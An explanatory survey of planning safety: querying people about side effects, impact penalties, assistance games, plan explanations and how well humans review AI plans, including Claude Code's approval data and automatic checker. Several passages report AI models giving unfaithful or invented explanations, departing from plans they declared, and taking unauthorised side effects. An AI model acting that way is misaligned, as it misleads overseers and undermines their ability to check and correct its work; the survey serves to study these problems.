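A planner can become less cautious by asking the person what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the world into free ones, which the robot may change; locked ones, which it may not; and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the person says otherwise. Asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the planner first works out which answers could affect its plan.

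In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The planner first assumes that it may change anything, and its best plan crosses a clean carpet. It then rules out changing the carpet and plans again, and the new plan moves a box and opens a door. It keeps ruling out the changes in its plans until they involve no new features. The carpet, two boxes and one door can affect the plan, but a third box and another door cannot, so the robot never asks about that box or door.

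If the robot can ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose robots in the park need permission to cross the flowerbed or a gravel shortcut. The path costs 14, the gravel 10 and the flowerbed 8. If the robot asks about the flowerbed, the worst outcome is that it is refused and takes the path when the gravel would have been allowed, a regret of 4 (14 − 10). If it asks about the gravel, the worst outcome is that it is refused and takes the path when the flowerbed would have been allowed, a regret of 6 (14 − 8). It therefore asks about the flowerbed.

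Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search for the best question and took less time. It also beat a simpler method that built up the question one step at a time, and its advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, covers cases where the robot has no permitted plan to start from. Its method asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

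A planner can also ask about the goal itself. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice training a program to book flights. She sets penalties for price and stopovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and with inverse reward design the program can infer from her function only which flight she likes best, not how she would rank the others. So it asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a cheap overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the second, it learns that she would pay to avoid flying at night. In simulation, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers. But the simulated Alice made exactly the kind of errors the method assumes, so real answers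 may be less informative.

### How many questions are too many

Someone training a program may accept five questions, but the more a planner doesn't know, the more it has to ask. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a problem with 50 unknown rewards. Its method found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, which is still more than a pedestrian would answer for a delivery robot. It needed fewer than 100 to prove that a policy was optimal.

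One response is to weigh the value of an answer against the trouble of giving it. In the original park, permission to cross the flowerbed would save the robot 6. If the chance of a yes is 10%, asking is worth 0.6 on average, so the robot should ask only if the penalty for interrupting somebody is less than that. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) lists recent work on language-model agents that uses this kind of calculation. It also warns that an agent can do harm by trying to find something out for itself, since just reading something can remove an option it needs later.

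Another approach is to ask people questions that are easier to answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose among question formats, such as asking for approval of an action, a correction or a demonstration. The robot considers what it has learned from each format, the effort involved and the chance that the person will reply. It also concentrates its questions on the kinds of situation where it has been most wrong about side effects. The method worked in four simulated settings, but it assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate. The robot also starts by assuming that none of its actions are harmful, so it can do damage in situations it hasn't yet asked about.

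People can sometimes avoid the questions by changing the environment instead of the planner. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) calls this environment shaping. In the park, it could mean putting a low fence around the tulips.

For current software agents, asking too few questions may be a bigger problem than asking too many. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. These were most common when the request was ambiguous, which is when a question would help most. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained smaller models to avoid unwanted actions, but this didn't teach any of them to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

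### Penalising changes to the world

A planner can also reduce side effects without finding out which ones people mind. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives the general form of the objective, U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures the planner's impact on the world and μ sets how much impact matters. R is hard to define because a penalty on every physical change would count the robot's tyre marks and the movement of a clock's hands.

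Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the robot could still achieve. They give it a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real one and replace its reward with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the stated reward for action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the robot could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking a. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to photograph tulips and to deliver letters across the pond. Their values are 6 and 14 if the robot does nothing, and 1 and 15 if it drives into the flowerbed, so the total change is 5 + 1 = 6. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6 / (6 + 14),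 or about 0.2. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that the robot has no incentive to gain abilities by avoiding being switched off.

The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in a small gridworld five were enough to keep the robot from pushing a crate into a corner from which it could never be removed. This seems to work because a stuck crate gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the one people really have. The full version of the method avoided the unwanted behaviour in all five of their gridworlds, while an ordinary learning program failed in three. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also scales to complex environments.

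With λ above 1, the robot never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, after which the robot could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The change in their values then equaled the sum that the formula divides it by, so the penalty was exactly λ. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, so the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot becomes useful, which at least makes the first mistakes harmless.

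Comparing the world with how it would have been if the robot had never acted can also backfire. In one gridworld, a robot collected a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase counted as a lasting impact. When the comparison was with the starting state instead, a robot blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person. The formula above avoids both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses the same comparison with a different measure, based on how many states the robot can still reach.

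Impact penalties don't require a model of the designer, but they do require a world model that includes the fact that wheels crush flowers. They also cannot distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones, so a robot could be penalized for watering dry tulips, because that also changes what is possible in the flowerbed.

### Learning the goal by working together

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ, the machine's action aᴿ and a goal θ that only the person knows. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, and it can keep learning as they work, whereas inverse reward design starts from a single reward function. The off-switch game is a smaller model related to the assistance game.

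Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the design in advance. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement-learning program learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The paper's own program predicts the house and the person's next actions separately, then uses a search to choose what to do.

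With a simulated person, this assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections, such as removing the remaining misplaced blocks after somebody broke one or two. This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour, but the test involved mistakes that were easy to undo, unlike crushing a tulip.

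The result also depended on predicting people well. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real players poorly. The best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot with a poor model of a person can take away that person's control. Two blocks are stacked, and a person and then a robot each add one more. The person wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a shape that needs both at the side. The robot initially gives the second shape a 20% probability and assumes that people act as though they were alone. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that this is the only correct move for the second shape but one of two correct moves for the L. It raises its probability for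 the second shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts its block on top and completes the L. If the person starts with the top block, the second shape is already impossible, so the person cannot get it with either move.

Their alternative is a robot that treats the person's move as a signal. Someone who wanted the L would do better to place the top block, which leaves no doubt about what is missing, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. But a person who wants the L and casually starts at the side will get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to such worries that the robot still gives people more control, and in this example it does, because each move leads to a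 different result. They tested the idea only in a simulated version of the block example, so it is unknown whether people would pick up the convention.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over enough rounds, the person and the assistant earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. That limit concerns the hardest possible games, and an assistant may do much better where goals have a familiar structure, as houses do.

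## Questioning a plan before it runs

A planner can ask only about features it already treats as uncertain, but a person looking at the finished plan can ask about anything in it. Suppose the park keeper sees the delivery robot's planned route on a map before the robot leaves gate A, and the route runs through the flowerbed. The map shows where the robot will go, but the keeper also needs to know why the planner chose this route over the paved path and what the park would have to give up to get the path instead.

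### Solving the problem again with a restriction

A contrastive question asks why the planner chose this plan rather than another. People often leave the alternative unsaid, which can lead to useless answers. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said it was because the money was there. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

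Their method, model restriction, makes the alternative explicit and has the planner work it out. In the park it would go like this:

1. The keeper asks, "Why does the robot cross the flowerbed rather than avoid it?"
2. A program turns the question into a constraint, that the plan must not enter any flowerbed cell.
3. The program adds this constraint to the original planning problem and leaves the rest unchanged.
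4. The same planner solves the restricted problem and returns the paved path.
5. A validator checks the new plan against the original problem, and the keeper sees both plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

The new plan raises the total cost from 8 to 14. The keeper learns that the path is open and that the planner rejected it because it cost 6 more. The keeper also learns that tulips cost no more per cell than paving, which should make the keeper suspicious of the cost map.

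The question has to use the planner's vocabulary. If the cells have no "flowerbed" label, the keeper can only rule out particular cells. If the keeper rules out the first flowerbed cell, the robot starts on the lawn and turns into the flowers one cell later, for a total of 9. Each further cell the keeper rules out delays the turn by one cell and adds 1 to the total. After six cells the total is 14, the same as for the path, so the keeper has to rule out a seventh before the path has the lower total. Krarup and colleagues expect people to build up constraints like this over several questions, and a user can return to any earlier version of the problem and try something else.

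The program forces an action into a plan by adding a new fact to the goal that only this action can make true. In the paper's warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf 8 minutes into the plan, long before a second robot, Jerry, brings the pallet. The user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least 8 minutes later. In the plan with this restriction, Tom prepares the shelf at minute 17 and gets in Jerry's way, which delays the delivery by 7.5 minutes. Tom also does nothing else useful while waiting, so the early start was sensible.

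But a forced action doesn't have to serve any purpose. If the keeper asks why the robot doesn't use the first paved cell, the planner can send it onto that cell, back to the gate and then across the tulips. Krarup and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

Any plan for the restricted problem also solves the original one, so adding a restriction can never improve on an optimal plan. But planners for large problems often return plans that aren't optimal, and answering a user's question can then produce a better one. Krarup and colleagues saw this repeatedly when they put 840 automatically generated questions to a planner. Answering a question usually took little longer than finding the original plan, and the median increase was below 4 seconds for every problem. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan in the time allowed, which leaves the user unsure whether the alternative is impossible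 or just hard to find.

### What people ask

To find out which questions people have, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They sorted them by what the person wanted explained (the examples here are from the park):

| Question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action? | 75 | Why does the robot enter the flowerbed? |
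| Why this action here and not that one? | 35 | Why does it leave the gate over the flowers and not the paving? |
| Why doesn't the plan include this action? | 17 | Why doesn't it use the path? |
| Why at this time? | 14 | Why does it set off at noon and not in the evening? |
| Why in this order? | 10 | Why does it deliver before it recharges? |
| Anything else | 17 | How does the planner work? |

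Krarup and colleagues count the questions in every row but the last, 90% of the total, as contrastive, and their method can answer all of these. But for the 75 questions in the top row, the alternative they supply is just a plan without the action. Someone who asks why the robot enters the flowerbed may want to know why it didn't take the path, or whether anyone told it about the flowers.

In a second study, 20 people used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them side by side without highlighting. The first group asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7) and had a median satisfaction of 4.0 out of 5, against 3.0. The paper interprets 4 as "somewhat agree", although its description of the scale would make 4 a mild disagreement. The participants' favourable comments support the first interpretation.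 The result is statistically significant, but the test appears to treat each person's several answers as if they came from different people, which would overstate its certainty. Satisfaction is also weak evidence that people understood the plan or would make better decisions about it.

Several participants wanted more than a comparison. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Seeing two totals doesn't help much if the person can't tell where the totals come from.

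### Correcting the person's picture of the task

In the park with the fenced-off flowerbed, there is a 20% chance that a barrier on the path will force the robot over the lawn. A keeper who believes the path is clear expects the restricted plan to cost 14, but its expected cost is 16.8, and the comparison doesn't explain the extra 2.8.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from this kind of mismatch. They argue that a plan surprises people when their model of the task differs from the planner's, and that an explanation should correct the difference. Write R for the planner's model, H for the person's, C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The explanation is the smallest set of changes that turns H into a model M with

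C(π, M) = C*(M)

Every change must be consistent with R. After the explanation, the person would have chosen the same plan or an equally good one. In the park, the only correction the keeper needs is that there is a 20% chance of a barrier after the sixth paved cell. The keeper doesn't need to hear about the penalty for crossing lawn or the location of the pond, because these are the same in both models.

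The paper's example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm before driving. The smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns.

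The method works less well on the original route through the tulips. If the keeper thinks crossing a flowerbed cell should cost 10, the route costs 80 in the keeper's model, and the smallest correction to that model is that each cell costs 1. The route makes sense with that correction, but the keeper should reject the correction and change the cost map. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to argue back and have the robot's model updated. The explanation is still useful here because it shows the keeper which number is wrong.

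A bigger practical difficulty is that the program needs a copy of the person's model in the same format as its own. The 2017 paper assumes the program has one, whereas model restriction works without it. The search for the smallest explanation can also be slow. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

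The following year, the same group tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), using a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made the commander's map out of date. They first asked 22 people to play the robot and explain its route by marking corrections on the commander's map. Most of those given no other instructions marked every difference, but most of those told to use as little information as possible produced the same minimal explanations as the algorithm. People therefore seem to give brief explanations when asked to, rather than by habit. Some also compared the route with particular alternatives, much as in model restriction.

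Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. The study shows that people can follow a correct explanation of a workable plan. Because every route could be carried out and every explanation was true, it doesn't show whether they would notice an unworkable plan or a false explanation.

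A robot can also avoid the need for explanations by doing what the person expects. In the same study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while plans that already made sense on the commander's map cost 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of about a third of those expected plans, perhaps because they weren't sure of their own judgement. The smallest explanation isn't always the best one to give, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations may be equally short but people find some more valuable than others.

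### Goals that cannot all be met

Sometimes the plan a person expected is impossible. In the example from Fouilhé and colleagues, the parent wants to cook dinner as well as go shopping and take the children to their match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening, so no plan can include all three.

A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if the parent drops any one of them. Here the only minimal conflict is {cooking, match}. The full set of three is also impossible, but it isn't minimal because dropping shopping doesn't make it possible. A minimal correction is a smallest set of goals the parent can drop so that a plan exists for the rest. There are two, {cooking} and {match}. Dropping shopping as well would be unnecessary.

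Each correction must remove at least one goal from every conflict. If the store also closed early, so that shopping clashed with the match, the conflicts would be {cooking, match} and {shopping, match}. The parent could then give up the match alone, or both cooking and shopping.

The program uses these sets to answer questions about a particular plan. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks why dinner is missing, the program looks up the conflict and names the match. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, it looks up the corrections and replies that they would need to cancel the match. It doesn't recommend this, because it has no information about how much either goal matters. The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so when there are many goals, a person or a program has to choose which conflicts to mention.

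In March 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues reported a study in which 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 possible activities. The activities had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each activity was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants earned a bonus for getting close to the best possible total of 27. All participants could ask about conflicts and corrections, and the same program computed the answers. Sixty-five participants chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers from templates. The other 66 used a chat in which GPT-4.1-mini translated their questions and put the answers into ordinary English.

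| | Menu | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the best possible score | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. The chat group asked half as many questions, but one chat question, such as "Can I enforce any other goals?", could set off many lookups. The group's average of 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 lookups. The software suggested 62% of the group's questions, a feature the team added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of any. Participants rated the chat as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

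People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the chat group, but not in the menu group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat benefits people who use it a lot. It may also mean that more motivated people both asked more questions and tried harder. Participants saw which goals a plan achieved but never the plan itself, which left out an important part of reviewing a plan. The study shows that a conversation makes conflicts easier to explore, but there is no evidence so far that people choose better goals as a result.

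### Whether the explanation matches the planner

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the plan. The explanations described so far are faithful, as long as the software works, because programs compute them from the planner's own model. For example, the claim that the path costs 6 more than the flowerbed comes from running the planner on both. A faithful explanation can still describe a bad model, as it does with the tulips. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could also deceive people with explanations it has marked as false if its corrections didn't have to agree with its model.

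Using a language model to phrase the answer can add errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the chat's question translations and found 91 correct, but they did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, for a simulated rover that has to drill at three sites within 24 hours. Their assistant can rerun the planner under other conditions when scientists ask. For example, forcing a different order of sites gave a plan of 24.45 hours instead of 20.15, which is a good answer to "Why not visit them in this order?"

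GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% for faithfulness when it had access to the planner and the mission documents, meaning that the planner's output or the documents supported its claims. It scored 72.6% without the documents and 26.7% with only the question. The last figure is a weak baseline because a model that hasn't seen the plan can only guess at it. Another language model assigned the scores, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

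The errors were concentrated in questions about why the path did something or how the planner worked, which is where a reviewer most needs help. The assistant answered these inconsistently, though it was consistent when it looked up a number or ran the planner. When asked how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. Claude Opus 4.8, in the same role, correctly reported how much time was left but then added a breakdown by segment that no tool had produced. Its overall score of 65.3% means little because the model that judged it agreed with people only half the time.

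When a language model writes the plan, there may be no separate planner to consult, and the explanation is the model's own account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such accounts are doubtful because language models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs and may generate what the user wants to hear. In its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

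Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer such a test. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If a is the accuracy without the explanation and b the accuracy with it, the score is

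(b − a) / (1 − a)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the score is 20%, because 4 of the possible 20 points were gained. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. This is evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions.

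But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would drive on. It's unclear whether better models will solve this. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, and they report that Siegel and colleagues (2025) found larger models more faithful while Matton and colleagues (2025) found them less so.

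All of these cases were choices between two answers, not plans with many steps, but the same test would suit plans. If an agent says it is crossing the lawn because the path may be blocked, a reviewer can tell it that the path is clear and see whether the plan changes.

A language-model agent may also depart from the plan it has just explained. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then carry out tasks on websites, in software and in a simulated household. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the agents completed all their declared steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, even though extra steps in between were allowed. They followed long plans least often. On software repairs, Qwen3.6-35B followed 48% of its shortest plans and about 4% of those with more than ten steps.

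Some of these departures were probably sensible, since an agent that finds the fault in a different file should look there. But a person who questioned and approved the original plan has not approved the new one. Oota and colleagues also built programs that hold the agent to the type of plan it declared. On the household tasks, these programs raised the success rate from 48% to 92%.

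## What people catch when they approve or edit plans

After the park keeper asks about the route through the tulips, the robot is still at gate A. Its software might wait for the keeper's permission, or it might announce the route and leave in ten seconds unless the keeper objects. The keeper can reject the route in both cases, but a keeper who is at lunch won't object in time, so the tulips are then safe only if the robot has to wait for permission.

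### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does all the planning, and at level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The levels in between would work like this in the park:

| Level | What the computer does | What the keeper sees | If the keeper does nothing |
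|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | Offers options or suggests one | Routes over the flowers, lawn and path, with their costs | The robot stays |
| 5 | Picks a plan and waits for approval | The flowerbed route and an "approve" button | The robot stays |
| 6 | Picks a plan and allows time for a veto | The flowerbed route and a countdown | The robot crosses the flowers |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | A message after the delivery | The robot crosses the flowers |
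| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only if asked or if it judges a report necessary | Perhaps nothing | The robot crosses the flowers |

The level doesn't show how carefully the person checks the plan. If a keeper at level 5 taps "approve" without reading, the tulips are no better protected than if the keeper had got a message after the delivery. The keeper's job also gets harder between levels 2 and 5. A keeper shown several routes can see that the path is open and costs 6 more, but a keeper shown only the flowerbed route has to think of the path unaided.

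One machine can have different levels of autonomy for different decisions. For example, engineers approve a Mars rover's route before it leaves, but the rover steers around obstacles by itself and the engineers see the result later.

### Two drives on Mars

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that is about to drive into sand. The Spirit rover drove into sand in 2009 and never moved again. Because of the signal delay, human drivers planned every route in advance for 28 years. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, plan two drives of the Perseverance rover, on 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL's engineers still had to approve the plans.

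JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude used high-resolution images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a continuous path with waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers had supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which the rover's human planners also use.

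The engineers then ran the commands through the rover simulation they use every day, which modelled more than 500,000 variables to check where the rover would be and predict hazards along the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, ground-level photographs showed the ripples more clearly than the images from orbit, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, and a NASA image shows that its track on the second day closely matched the planned one.

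Claude had not seen the ground-level photographs. (This is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners.) The only edit that either organisation describes therefore relied on information that the planner lacked. Claude could not have seen the need for it by criticising its own plan, and a reviewer with only the orbital images might have missed it too.

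The engineers had other advantages. The rover would stay parked until they sent the commands, so they could take their time. They knew from experience what kind of ground traps a wheel. The simulator turned the code into predicted positions, so they didn't have to work out the effect of each command themselves.

All this makes the drives a good model of how to review a plan, but they are weak evidence of how much reviewers catch. There were only two drives, the plans were good to begin with, and nobody planted a mistake to see whether the engineers would find it. The engineers expect Claude to halve their planning time. The benefit would be clear if they spent less time drawing routes, but more doubtful if they spent less time checking them.

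### Editing an assistant's plans

Most people who review a plan have neither a simulator nor years of practice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well such people do, using 248 participants from a crowdsourcing site. An assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and carried them out in a simulated environment. Three plans were correct and the other three had flaws.

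The researchers varied participants' involvement in planning and execution separately. Some could edit the plan before it ran by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could check each action during execution and approve it, comment on it or replace it. One group could do both, and another could do neither. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

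| What participants could change | Average plan quality | Calibrated trust in the plan | Tasks executed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 51% | 54% |
| Actions only | 3.8 | 50% | 53% |
| Plan only | 3.6 | 50% | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 3.7 | 50% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, a statistically significant difference, but did not significantly change how often tasks were executed correctly. Most of the decline was in plans that were correct to begin with, which all started with a score of 5.0 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. One of these plans was for setting a 7:30 alarm for every weekday and moving Thursday's to the evening. The assistant did this correctly for 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups that could not edit the plan, but for only 75% and 82% in the two groups that could.

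Editing improved one flawed plan, which put the two currency transactions the user wanted into a single step. The software turned each step into one action, so it always dropped one of the transactions, and none of the participants who had to accept the plan got the right result. Those who could edit it had a "split step" button and a tutorial that explained the rule, but only 10% to 13% of them got both transactions.

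Participants were right about half the time when judging whether a plan could be trusted. They trusted nearly every plan rather than guessing, and half of the original plans were correct. Participants who could not edit the plans judged the flawed ones trustworthy about 87% of the time. Being able to edit did not make people noticeably better at telling good plans from bad ones.

Checking actions helped most where the fault was easy to see. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but during execution the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of participants who couldn't change anything got a correct trip, compared with 23% of those who could check the actions. Participants could spot the mistake by comparing the itinerary on the screen with the instructions, but most still missed it.

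GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and the participants had no money at stake beyond a bonus of 5p for each good plan and each correct result. He and colleagues also excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which makes editing look a little safer than it was. A current model would write fewer flawed plans, which would improve the results overall. But more of the edits would then be made to plans that were already correct, where editing did the most harm.

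The two missing features were probably the ones that the rover engineers had. A participant looking at the currency plan had to remember how the software would interpret a step, but a simulator could have shown that it would carry out one transaction instead of two. This is a guess, since the study did not test a preview, but it would be easy to check.

### Approving one action after another

Programmers now approve more machine-made decisions than almost anyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and for a long time it asked before each action by default. Users approve 97% of these requests according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 93% according to another Anthropic post.

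An approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, someone who approved 97% of them could be judging every one correctly. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command (approving it did nothing). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

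Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic checker, a kind of runtime monitor, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. It also blocked most of the commands that testers had blocked, missing only 6. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding the human reviewer would have raised the share by about half a percentage point.

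These figures come from a company explaining why it was about to replace the requests with the checker. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes could do no harm, and a developer may well be more careful with a live database. But Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

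Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Plans are easier to judge than shell commands because they come up less often and describe what the agent is trying to do. Users may be catching more mistakes in plans, or they may just have more opinions about them. People reject plans for many reasons, including a change of mind, and Anthropic has not published a test of whether users catch faults planted in plans. The edits in the study by He and colleagues show that people can change a plan to suit their opinions without catching its mistakes.

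Many users give up on approving single actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by the time they had 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who were new to it. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

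Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, they have gone from level 5 to something like level 6, but without a set time limit for vetoing an action. This may be a sensible use of their attention. But interruptions would also become more common if experienced users gave the agent harder tasks, and the study doesn't show how much the agent had already done before someone stopped it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

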